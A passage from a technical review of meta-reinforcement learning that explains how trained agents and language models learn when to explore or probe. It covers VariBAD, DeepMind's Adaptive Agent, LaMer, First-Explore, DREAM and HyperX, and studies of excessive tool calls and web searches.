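where C is the total cost of its tool calls and δ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, the likelier one has a probability of 0.7, and a tool with a cost of 1 identifies the right answer 80% of the time. Answering now scores 0.7 on average. One tool call raises the chance of being right to 0.8, for an average score of 0.72 if δ is 0.9 and 0.64 if δ is 0.8. The agent should use the tool in the first case and answer at once in the second. The tool returns only evidence, and the agent need not see its score during the trial. It can learn what the score rewards through changes to its weights in training.

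Developers often add rewards for individual steps, because a single score at the end gives the network little guidance. Wu and colleagues proved that this is safe only if, after every history, each action that is best for the step rewards is also best for the final outcome. If the step reward for the unknown arm were always 0.3, whatever earlier pulls had shown, an agent would learn never to try it. One safe method is to reward changes in a measure of progress, set up so that the added rewards cancel out over the trial. When Wu and colleagues trained transformers on different rewards, without showing them the right actions, the models learned different decision rules. Bringing the step rewards closer to the true value of each action shifted the models' choices in the same direction. The differences also appeared in a pretrained language model and persisted when the researchers reworded the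 task.

### Training agents to be cautious

Even if all four assumptions hold, the agent maximizes only its average return. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that this makes it neutral to risk and ambiguity. Risk means the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known, as in roulette, while ambiguity means the probabilities are unknown. Many people avoid both, and a designer might want an agent to do so too.

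An agent that is neutral to risk doesn't care whether it gets 0 for certain or has an equal chance of winning or losing 1. To change this, Grau-Moya and colleagues alter the outcomes that the agent experiences in training. If an outcome o normally has probability T(o), and the agent currently values it at V(o), the program produces it with a probability proportional to

T(o) × e^(βV(o))

When β is negative, bad outcomes become more common, as if the world were working against the agent. For small β, the agent learns to value each action at approximately

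mean + β × variance

so a negative β makes it avoid risk and a positive β makes it seek risk.

This can stop an agent from probing. In the original ten-round game, the total is 10 if the first pull of the unknown arm succeeds and 4.5 if it fails. With β = −0.5, training would reduce successes to about 2.7% of first pulls, so trying the unknown arm would seem worth only 4.65. The agent would play safe for 5, although trying the arm earns 6.15 on average.

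The team tested the method with two urns of colored marbles, where the color drawn determined the reward. One urn always gave the same reward, and the other gave varying rewards. Agents trained with β = −1 mostly chose the predictable urn, and those trained with higher values of β chose the risky one more often. In a version where the agents had to discover what was in the urns, those with a β of zero or less always drew from the predictable urn first. They could learn everything about that urn from a single draw, so even the cautious agents' first choice was informative.

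Ambiguity needs a different treatment. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether an arm has a 30% or a 5% chance of being good. A Bayesian who considers these equally likely averages them to 17.5%, expects 5.46 from trying the arm over ten rounds, and tries it. An agent that avoids ambiguity can instead judge each action by its worst case. At 5%, the expected return from trying the arm is 4.78, so this agent takes the safe option.

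To train this kind of sensitivity, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained a group of agents separately on the same tasks. The agents gave similar estimates in familiar situations and different ones in new situations, so their disagreement was a sign of novelty. The team then trained a top-level policy that based its choices on the group's estimates. Its training also included blue marbles, which the group had never seen. If blue marbles had lost reward in training, the policy later avoided yellow marbles, which neither the policy nor the group had seen. If blue marbles had earned reward, it sought out the yellow ones.

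The same thing happened in a grid world where agents walked around collecting marbles. Agents that had done well from unfamiliar marbles collected more of a new gray kind than agents that had done badly. The agents that had done badly also collected slightly fewer of the green marbles they knew to be good, because avoiding the gray ones made the green ones harder to reach.

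## The probing that trained agents learn

In coin and bandit problems, researchers can calculate what a Bayes-optimal agent would do and compare a trained network's behavior with it. In larger tasks they usually can't, so they measure how an agent's return rises from one episode to the next and compare it with the returns of agents that already know the task or were trained differently.

### Learning a belief by prediction

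In 2016, Duan and colleagues introduced RL², and Wang and colleagues published much the same idea in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. As Zintgraf and colleagues explain, both methods rely on the memory of a recurrent network, and neither sets aside part of that memory for a belief about the task. The network has to learn what to remember from how remembering it affects the return.

VariBAD, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides the work among three networks:

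- The encoder reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a belief about the task.
- The decoder takes a possible task drawn from that belief and predicts the states and rewards of the whole trial.
- The policy chooses an action from the current state and the belief.

The encoder describes a task by a few numbers, together called *m*, and outputs a mean and a variance for each number rather than a probability for each possible task. A high variance means the agent is still unsure. The policy receives both the means and the variances, so it can learn to probe when the variances are high and exploit when they are low.

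At each step *t*, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to increase

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_(t−1))

Here q_t is the belief after *t* steps, *m* is a draw from that belief, and τ is the trial's complete record of states and rewards. The first term is higher when the decoder, given the actions, predicts the record well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the previous one, so changing the belief lowers the objective unless the change improves the predictions enough to offset this penalty.

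The encoder's input covers only the past, but the decoder must also predict what comes later in the trial. The encoder therefore has to infer things the agent hasn't seen yet, such as where a reward could still be, and not just store past observations.

VariBAD's policy learns from the return, as in other meta-RL methods. Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually didn't need to train the encoder on the return as well, because training it on prediction alone was enough for it to represent a belief about the task. The policy then learned when more information was worth gathering. The agent doesn't use the decoder after training. Without the decoder and its prediction objective, VariBAD is the same as RL².

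### Searching a grid

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested VariBAD on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and looks for an invisible goal, which can be anywhere except close to the start. It earns 1 for every step on the goal and loses 0.1 for every step elsewhere. Each episode lasts 15 steps. Each step of delay in reaching the goal lowers the return by 1.1, so a good search covers the possible cells with as few revisits as possible.

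In a typical run, the trained agent's decoder predicted no reward for cells the agent had already visited, and the agent kept moving through the others until it found the goal. The variances in its belief then dropped almost to zero.

The benchmark was an agent that knew where the goal was. A Bayes-optimal agent earns as much as this informed agent from the second episode on. VariBAD did so from the third, averaged over 20 training runs. Thompson sampling needed six episodes, because on the way to each new guess it often crosses cells it has already ruled out.

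VariBAD was also tested on simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed or walk with unfamiliar body parameters. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and they performed almost as well as a policy that was given the task. RL² did worse than VariBAD on one of the running tasks and learned less steadily. PEARL, a method similar to Thompson sampling, began to do well only in the third episode.

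A belief learned by prediction can still be poor. Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an encoder learns little from predicting rewards when rewards are sparse. They add a second belief about what tasks have in common, such as the pulling involved in opening both a window and a drawer. Their agent did better than earlier methods on robot tasks with sparse rewards.

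Another failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same belief whatever the agent has seen. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, avoid it by making the last part of the model simple enough for exact Bayesian updates. A neural network turns each observation into features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the model assumes that

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + noise

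with a similar equation for the next state. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on differ from task to task, and the agent updates its belief about them with an exact formula. The order of the observations doesn't affect the result, unlike in the transformers that failed the shuffling test. You and Kurniawati compared their method with eight others, including VariBAD and RL², and it had the highest overall score on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

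Agents without a separate belief about the task can also do well. Hoppmann and Scholz describe tests on simulated robot arms in which TrMRL, a transformer trained the same way as RL², did at least as well as VariBAD in every episode after the first. VariBAD did slightly better in the first, when an agent knows least about its task.

### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), the subject of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, faces a far wider range of tasks. It moves through a simulated 3D world, which it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a sphere and a cube might turn into a pyramid. AdA always knows the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. Some rules destroy objects it needs, so careless experiments can make the goal unreachable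 for the rest of the episode.

AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, in trials of one to six episodes, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The training program favored tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, which it identified by errors in AdA's predictions of its own future reward. It used only errors from the last episode of each trial, because large errors earlier may just mean that the agent is still exploring. This selection also changed how often AdA trained on each kind of task, so the prior it learned would differ from the mix in the pool.

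In DeepMind's AdA, the transformer's memory feeds directly into the policy, much as in RL². DeepMind's paper describes no separate belief network, although Hoppmann and Scholz call AdA a transformer-based version of VariBAD. A plain recurrent network of about the same total size adapted much less well.

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. On over 80% of them, it did better in its last episode when it had more episodes, with an especially large improvement from one episode to two. Versions trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Training on up to 24 episodes, with a longer memory, let the agent keep improving in trials of more than half an hour.

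Thirty hand-designed single-player tasks make AdA's behavior easier to follow. In one of them, AdA has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. In its first episodes, AdA tries different combinations until it makes the cube or reaches a dead end. Later it goes to the right objects more directly. By the eighth episode, it does almost as well as a copy with extra training on these tasks.

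A hundred people played the same 30 tasks after practicing on 23 others. Both AdA and the players improved with more episodes, and AdA improved at least as fast, especially early on. The comparison of raw scores is less certain because players reported a lag in the controls. Some people solved a task that AdA could not, in which the player had to bring two objects together without touching either one. The solution is to push them with a third object, but AdA had almost never met a situation like this in training.

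Results on another pair of tasks suggest that AdA had learned an unhelpful prior. The tasks are identical except that the goal is a black cube on the left in one and a yellow cube on the right in the other. When given only a few episodes, AdA did worse on the yellow-cube task. The team suspects that training gave it a preference for black cubes or for going left.

Showing AdA a solution in the first episode removed much of this difference, because the demonstration gave it information it would otherwise have had to find by experimenting. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, but it used them well when the route was short or the solution involved one or two rules. When there were more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and went on experimenting.

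### Did AdA give up reward to learn?

In a trial of eight episodes, an agent may earn more overall by exploring in the first episode, even if that lowers its score there. To test whether AdA did this, the DeepMind team compared its first-episode scores in one-episode and eight-episode trials. AdA's inputs included the number of episodes left, so it could have explored more in the longer trials, but the scores were almost identical. AdA also did as well in one-episode trials as an agent trained only on those.

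That could be the best policy for these tasks. In one of the hand-designed tasks, one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per episode. An agent that remembers its earlier choices succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third. It improves quickly without giving up any reward at the start, because the choice most likely to succeed is also the most informative one.

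The team's other explanation is that training made AdA short-sighted. AdA was trained on the rewards from every episode, not just the last, with later rewards discounted. This did not directly encourage it to give up early reward and may have discouraged it. DREAM and a later method, First-Explore, instead train exploration and exploitation separately. It is unclear from the scores which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't calculate how often giving up early reward would have been worthwhile. AdA is good evidence that meta-RL can produce orderly experiments, but it doesn't show that the agent will give up reward to do them.

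Scores also give little information about how an agent searches. *METTA* (2026) measures this more directly in mazes, using the share of the maze an agent visits and the overlap between the places it visits in consecutive episodes. Its agent, which uses a neural memory, covered more of the maze, had less overlap between episodes, and needed fewer steps than the methods it was tested against.

### Training a language model to use several attempts

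A language model can read about its earlier attempts in its prompt, so it might be able to explore without meta-training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the models of that time did not explore reliably without substantial help.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, when it played MineSweeper on a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines. Opening a safe cell reveals how many of its neighbors contain mines, and opening a mine ends the attempt. When prompted to reflect on each failed attempt, the untrained model solved 5.5% of boards on the first attempt and 9.8% within three.

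They then trained the model with LaMer, their meta-RL method, which allows up to three attempts at each task. Suppose that *g₁* is the reward still to come in the first attempt after some action, and that *g₂* and *g₃* are the rewards from the later attempts. LaMer gives the action a return of

g₁ + γ′g₂ + γ′²g₃

where γ′ is the discount from one attempt to the next. A success earns 10 and a failure earns 0. With γ′ at its default of 0.6, and ignoring the discount within each attempt, an action in the first attempt gets a return of 10 if that attempt succeeds, 6 if the second does and 3.6 if only the third does. A failed attempt can therefore be worthwhile if it helps the next one. In ordinary RL training, a failure counts as 0 even if it reveals where a mine is. LaMer also trains the model to write useful reflections, by rewarding each one according to the result of the following attempt.

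Jiang and colleagues also used three other environments. In Webshop, the agent searches an online store for a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks in a home described in text. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets. In all of them, the model knows its goal from the instructions, so it doesn't need to look for a scoring rule as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But it may not know where the mines, the product or the household objects are.

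The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. The baseline is GiGPO, the best of the four ordinary RL algorithms tested.

| Environment | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
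| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

A model with ordinary training gained very little from extra attempts. In MineSweeper, two more attempts raised its success rate by 3.1 points, compared with 30.3 points for LaMer.

Part of the difference was that LaMer had a record of its earlier attempts, while the ordinary RL model started each attempt afresh. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave it the same record. The ordinary model's success rate within three attempts rose to 60.4% in MineSweeper and 47.9% in Sokoban, and fell slightly to 74.0% in Webshop. LaMer was still well ahead in all three, so most of its advantage came from training the model to use the record.

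### The price of the first attempt

LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt in two of the three environments, by 7.9 points in MineSweeper and 5.6 points in Webshop. One would expect this from an agent that uses part of its first attempt to gather information.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much a later success counts. Using the table's figures and again ignoring the discount within attempts, LaMer's average return in MineSweeper is about 6.0 with γ′ at 0.6, compared with 5.4 for ordinary RL. The two methods have equal returns when γ′ is about 0.36 in MineSweeper and about 0.33 in Webshop. If a success on the second attempt is worth less than a third of one on the first, ordinary RL is better in both environments.

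Another possible cause of the lower first score is that LaMer had less practice at first attempts. To keep the amount of training data equal, Jiang and colleagues ran 24 separate attempts at each task for ordinary RL, but eight trials of up to three attempts for LaMer, which gave LaMer only a third as many first attempts. LaMer also did not always score lower on the first attempt. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, it scored higher in both environments tested, by 47.7% to 39.1% in MineSweeper and by 17.6% to 5.9% in Sokoban.

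In Sokoban, an agent can make good use of several attempts without probing. The whole board is visible and the rules are known, so an agent with unlimited time to think would have nothing to find out. LaMer still improved from 42.4% to 55.9% over three attempts, probably by learning from mistakes in its plans, such as pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied each model's play was by sampling many attempts at the same task, grouping identical ones and calculating the entropy of the groups. The untrained model varied the most. Ordinary RL training made play much more uniform, and LaMer kept more of the variety than ordinary RL did. But variety alone isn't evidence of probing, since an agent that moves at random also varies a lot, and the untrained model rarely succeeded.

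The reflections were important to LaMer's results, although they don't always make sense. One published example from MineSweeper advises the agent to open cells away from those already revealed, then recommends cells next to revealed numbers. Even so, the model did best when it kept only its reflections. It solved 80.5% of boards within three attempts, compared with 74.4% when it also kept the full record of moves and 69.5% when it kept only the moves. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone give shorter and more focused guidance.

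### How much later attempts should count

Jiang and colleagues trained models with several values of the discount γ′ and compared their success within three attempts. A value of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper, where a deliberately informative first attempt may be more useful. They conclude that the right balance between early and late rewards depends on the environment.

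The results in Sokoban and Webshop also show that training does not always find the best policy. A trial ends at the first success, so with γ′ = 1 and no discount within attempts, the expected return is exactly 10 times the chance of succeeding within three attempts. If training always found the best policy, γ′ = 1 would therefore give the highest success rate. An intermediate value did best, which suggests that it made the policy easier to learn. One possible reason is that a higher γ′ gives early actions more credit for later successes they did little to cause.

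### New tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested whether agents learn a way of searching that works on new tasks or only where to look in their training tasks. In ALFWorld, they trained models on four kinds of household task: moving an object, examining one under a light, cleaning one and heating one. They then tested the models on two new kinds, cooling an object and moving two objects.

LaMer solved 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the tasks with two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. It also did better on new examples of the four familiar kinds of task, but the gains were small for moving (2.2 points) and heating (2.9 points). A uniform improvement across all tasks therefore doesn't fully explain its advantage on new kinds.

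These tasks were only partly new, since cooling an object involves much the same search as heating one, in the same sort of house and with similar commands. The team also made Sokoban and MineSweeper harder by adding boxes and mines. Both models did worse, but LaMer stayed ahead at every level, by 10 points on the hardest version of Sokoban and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper.

LaMer has to run the attempts in each trial one after another, so training took about twice as long as ordinary RL. Other researchers have taught language models to explore in different ways. In *Training a generally curious agent* (2025), Tajwar and colleagues trained models on recorded interactions from many environments, so the quality of the exploration in those recordings matters. In *e3* (2025), Setlur and colleagues trained models to explore different lines of reasoning within a single answer. According to Jiang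 and colleagues, such work either relies on recorded data or addresses problems that don't involve interacting with an environment.

Several projects in 2026 extended meta-RL across episodes. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward from the final episode as the training objective. The method is designed for settings with several agents, where it helps to find out how the others play and then take advantage of it. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) starts from a pretrained language model, as LaMer does, and reports substantial improvements on varied tasks that the model had not seen in training.

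## Where learned probing falls short of the optimum or goes beyond it

Meta-training produces a Bayes-optimal agent only if it finds the best policy and the training tasks match those the agent meets later. When training gets stuck on a poor policy, the agent often probes too little. When the tasks differ, for instance because training didn't penalize looking things up, it may probe too much. Researchers have found the first problem mainly in small games and mazes, and the second mainly in language models that use tools.

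### Why an unskilled agent learns not to explore

In the two-arm game with 10 rounds, trying the unknown arm earns 6.15 on average and playing safe earns 5. An agent averages 6.15 only if it makes good use of what it finds out, which an untrained network doesn't do. It may go back to the safe arm after the unknown arm pays 1, or keep pulling the unknown arm after it pays 0.

Suppose that in each of the nine rounds after its probe, the agent picks the better arm with probability r. Its average total is

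0.3 + 9 × [0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5r) + 0.7 × 0.5r] = 1.65 + 4.5r

The 0.3 at the start is the average reward from the probe. The first part inside the brackets covers a good arm, where the right choice earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0.5. The second part covers a bad arm, where the right choice earns 0.5 and the wrong one earns 0.

With r = 1 the total is 6.15, as before. With r = 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, the total is 3.9, or 1.1 less than the safe arm gives. Probing beats the safe arm only when r is above about 0.74.

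As long as r is below 0.74, probing earns less on average than playing safe, so reinforcement learning makes the agent probe less. But the agent can only practise using a probe's result in trials where it has probed. If it probes in half of 1,000 trials, it gets 500 chances to learn what a 1 or a 0 means for its next choice, compared with ten if it probes in only 1% of them. With so little practice, its skill stops improving and it settles on the safe arm.

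A longer game hardly helps. With 100 rounds, the threshold for r is still 0.70, and an agent with r = 0.5 loses 10.1 by probing, compared with 1.1 in the shorter game. Even if the probe round didn't count, r would have to exceed 0.7 for probing to help over the nine later rounds, because an agent that always played safe would be right 70% of the time.

### Two policies instead of one

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, show that this trap catches several well-known meta-RL methods. It appears when exploring lowers the immediate reward and pays off only if the agent then exploits reliably. Their solution, First-Explore, is to train two policies:

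- The exploit policy tries to get the highest return in a single episode, using the record of earlier exploration.
- The explore policy gets credit when its episode helps the exploit policy beat the best return so far.

The reward the explore policy collects doesn't count during training, so a low score while exploring no longer discourages exploration. After training, the program tests different numbers of exploring episodes, k, and keeps the one with the highest total reward. In the two-arm game, the total would be 5 with k = 0 and 6.15 with k = 1. With k = 2, it would be 5.8 if the explore policy pulled the same arm twice. The reward lost by exploring therefore matters only at this last step, when the agent already knows how to use what it finds.

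Norman and Clune tested First-Explore on a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms' mean rewards are drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, so a typical one is worse than the first arm, but the best of the nine is usually much better. First-Explore's total reward averaged 127.7, compared with 56.1 for RL². In four of its five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, for a total of 50.

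The researchers then reduced the first arm's payment to 0. RL²'s score rose to 117.9, even though the game now offered less reward. This is strong evidence that the sure reward had caused the failure, since RL² could learn to explore once exploring no longer meant giving up that reward.

VariBAD and HyperX, which adds exploration bonuses to VariBAD, were also tested in two other environments. The table shows the average total reward, but has no bandit scores for these two methods because they did badly even when the first arm gave a reward of 0.

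| Environment | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with one fixed arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and sees only its own position. Eight hidden objects are each worth between −4 and 2. Visiting an unknown object loses 1 on average, but a third of the objects are positive and worth 1 on average. If the agent returns n times to an object that turned out to be positive, and never to a negative one, the visit and the returns together are worth

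−1 + n/3

so exploring pays only if the agent can return more than three times. It has ten episodes, which is enough for a skilled agent. RL² and VariBAD learned to hardly move at all. When no object was worth less than 0, they scored 7.2 and 9.6, compared with 11.1 for First-Explore.

In Ray Maze, the agent has four episodes in a maze with three visible goals. Each goal has a 30% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth −1, and only the first one the agent reaches in an episode counts. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot. The best policy tries one goal in the first episode and, if that goal was bad, another in the second, for an average of at most 0.64. An agent that always explored for one episode could average at most 0.5. A fixed switch from exploring to exploiting can therefore reduce reward, and Norman and Clune suggest that a later version of such an agent could learn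 when to switch.

Their explore policy also ignores penalties. In their example, a robot chef trying out a new recipe damages the kitchen or endangers people despite receiving negative rewards. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy's training.

### Working out what is worth knowing

Liu and colleagues described a similar trap in 2020. A robot chef benefits from looking for ingredients only if it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them. In their tests, exploring in the first episode didn't lower the agent's score. Agents still got stuck, as one would expect from the threshold of 0.7 for a probe with no penalty.

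Their method, DREAM, avoids the trap by giving the exploitation policy the answer during training. Every training task has an ID number, μ. One network turns this ID into a code, z, which the exploitation policy can see. Training then maximizes

E[return] − λ I(z; μ)

Here I(z; μ) measures how much information the code contains about the ID, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is an information bottleneck that removes anything from the code that the policy doesn't need. In a kitchen, the code would keep the location of the ingredients and leave out the color of the walls. The agent can now learn to cook without exploring first.

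The exploration policy learns to find the information in the code. At each step it earns

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c

where q is a second network's estimate of how likely the code is, given what the agent has seen, and c is a small penalty for each step. This reward doesn't depend on how well the agent exploits. After training, the agent no longer receives a useful ID, so it works out the code from its exploration.

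When Liu and colleagues removed the bottleneck, the agent wasted its exploration on the unhelpful gray buses in their grid world. In tasks without such distractions, removing the bottleneck made little difference.

Liu and colleagues also built a 3D environment in which a sign behind a barrier names a color. Collecting the object of that color earns 1, and collecting the wrong one loses 1. Only DREAM learned to walk around the barrier and read the sign. The methods that trained exploration and exploitation together learned to avoid all the objects and scored about 0. Liu and colleagues also proved that, in a simple setting, RL² needs more training than DREAM by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. DREAM's advantage depends on labeled training tasks, which are easy to get when designers draw the tasks from a list.

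### What a temporary bonus can fix

HyperX, introduced in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021), keeps a single policy and adds two bonuses during meta-training. The first rewards the agent for reaching new combinations of physical state and belief, so it can receive a bonus for returning to a familiar place once its belief has changed. Early in training the beliefs mean little, so the second rewards the agent for going where VariBAD's decoder predicts badly, which provides data for learning better beliefs. The weights of both bonuses fall to zero by the end of training so that the final policy doesn't keep exploring for its own sake.

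In one test, a treasure is hidden somewhere on a circle around a mountain. The agent can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb the mountain, see where the treasure is and go straight there. Climbing is the better strategy, even though each step on the mountain carries a higher penalty. HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs, while VariBAD learned to walk around the circle.

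In another test, a simulated robot has to run either forward or backward, and it gets no reward for running until it is some distance from the start. HyperX scored about 820 and VariBAD about −1. An agent given the exact Bayesian belief at every step, but no bonus, scored −3, so a correct belief is not enough if the agent never learns how to act on it.

A temporary bonus may still not get an agent out of the trap. In the two-arm game, an agent with r = 0.5 needs a bonus above 1.1 to keep probing, and it needs some bonus until r reaches 0.74. If the bonus disappears before then, the agent goes back to the safe arm.

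In Norman and Clune's Dark Treasure Rooms experiments, HyperX moved around more than the other methods, but mostly over squares it had already visited, and it didn't learn to exploit what it found. As its exploration bonus faded, it learned to stay still. Training it ten times as long only slowed this down. In the mountain task, by contrast, the extra penalty was small and the agent only had to walk to a place it had seen. These results suggest that a fading bonus works when rewards are rare or exploring has a small penalty, but not when an agent needs a lot of skill to recover what it loses.

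### Later attempts

*Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this problem as a reason why robots need so much data when they learn exploration and control together. Its method first learns about the tasks with a simplified robot and then reuses that knowledge on more complex ones.

For language models that search for information, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option that ignores the reward from chosen exploration episodes, so that only the later episodes affect training. Exploring in those chosen episodes then doesn't lower the reward used for training, but the agent must still learn to use what it finds.

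Some agents learn to explore with a single policy and no bonus. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* proposes three conditions for this: the environment has recurring patterns, the agent can remember them, and training gives early actions credit for later rewards. In its experiments, agents stopped exploring when either the recurring patterns or memory was removed. Norman and Clune's bandit shows that these conditions are not always enough, because RL² met all three and still got stuck when one arm offered a sure reward. LaMer also uses a single policy, but it learned to use its first attempt to help later ones. It may have avoided getting stuck because it started from a pretrained language model, which could already make some use of its earlier attempts.

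### When probes are free in training

An agent can also learn to probe too much. A policy is optimal only for the tasks it trained on. If probing never lowered the agent's return on those tasks, then by Good's theorem it had no reason to avoid probing, and it got no practice at deciding whether information is worth the return given up to get it.

In the one-round game, a test that is right 80% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.55. If using the test carries no penalty in training, the agent learns to use it every time. If using it later carries a penalty of 0.2, an agent with the same habit averages 0.35, when it could average 0.5 by skipping the test. The test that is right 60% of the time has no value in this game, so without a penalty, training gives the agent no reason to use it or avoid it, and its behavior may depend on chance during training.

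The agent can also fail to avoid dangers that were absent in training. If the unknown arm was harmless in training but in real use has a 30% chance of permanently stopping all payments, trying it earns only about 4.3 over 10 rounds, less than playing safe. The agent still pulls the arm because its weights no longer change. It could avoid this mistake if some arms had been dangerous in training and it had learned to recognize them.

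### Excess tool calls in language models

Language models that can run code or search the web offer a way to test the argument, because developers often reward only the final answer. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a simple condition for when a model should call a tool:

increase in the chance of a right answer > cost of the call / reward for a right answer

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each call subtracts 0.05, a call is worth making only if it raises the chance of being right by more than five percentage points. Without that penalty, an increase of 0.01 percentage points is enough.

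Researchers trained models to solve math problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding only correct answers. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. The researchers then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call. Across three sets of problems, the average number of rounds fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for this model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.9 points for the larger one.

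Most of the calls had been unnecessary, since the penalty removed them and hardly changed accuracy. But the smaller model's accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, so some of the calls it no longer made may have been useful. Also, a Python call performs a calculation, which isn't quite the same as revealing a hidden fact about the task.

Another cause is that models misjudge what they already know, as Zeng and colleagues also found. Qwen3-8B made about 2.2 calls per problem even on problems it nearly always solved without tools. On problems they usually solved without tools, five of six frontier models did worse when they could use them, and the average accuracy of all six fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose the problems by the models' scores without tools. But free information would never make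 an ideal agent do worse, so any real loss means that the models handled the results badly.

Web search is closer to probing. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced how often the models correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones, from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the computation it used kept rising. Developers trained the models in different ways, so these results show that excess searching is common but don't establish that not penalizing searches in training caused it.

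Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which Python is useful. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index. The model was then more likely to search when the tag was present. On simple math problems, it searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it.

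These searches had no direct effect on the reward if the final answer was right, so training did little to discourage them. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call that another language model classified as unnecessary, the search rate on tagged problems fell to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy.

A model trained on the same questions without tags searched on less than 2% of the simple math problems, even though its searches weren't penalized either. Unpenalized probes therefore don't always lead to excessive probing. In this experiment, the model also had to learn a false association between the tag and searching, which formed only when the model had learned to use the tool well. Similar tags for Python had little effect, probably because the model made little progress on the math problems in training.

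These experiments provide direct evidence that agents probe wastefully when training doesn't penalize it. The harm was limited to wasted time and computing power and, in some cases, worse answers. The experiments didn't test whether an agent that learned to probe where probing does little harm would keep doing so where it does serious harm.

### Putting a price on probes

Agents don't always learn to respond to a penalty for probing, even though adding one to the training reward is the obvious remedy. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model to read data from a file without telling it the file's format. The model could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format and run its code. Both actions lowered the final score by amounts that the model knew, which varied from task to task. The file's name gave a hint about the format.

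Guessing first makes sense when the penalty for running code is small and the file name is a strong hint. After RL training, the model never guessed first, even when the penalty for running code was smaller than the penalty for a test. It had seen many file names with their formats but had not learned to use them as a prior. Ding and colleagues then trained a small separate network to estimate the format probabilities from the file name, and included these estimates in the model's prompt. With them, the model began to adjust its testing to the penalties. Its average score after training was 0.268, compared with 0.259 without the estimates, so the fixed habit had lowered its reward by only about 3%.

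In a simpler game, one of three boxes contains a prize, and each check multiplies the reward by γ. The best policy is to stop checking once the most likely box has a probability above γ. When a model was given the probabilities, it followed this policy in 94% of games without extra training, so it could weigh the information from another check against the reward lost by checking.

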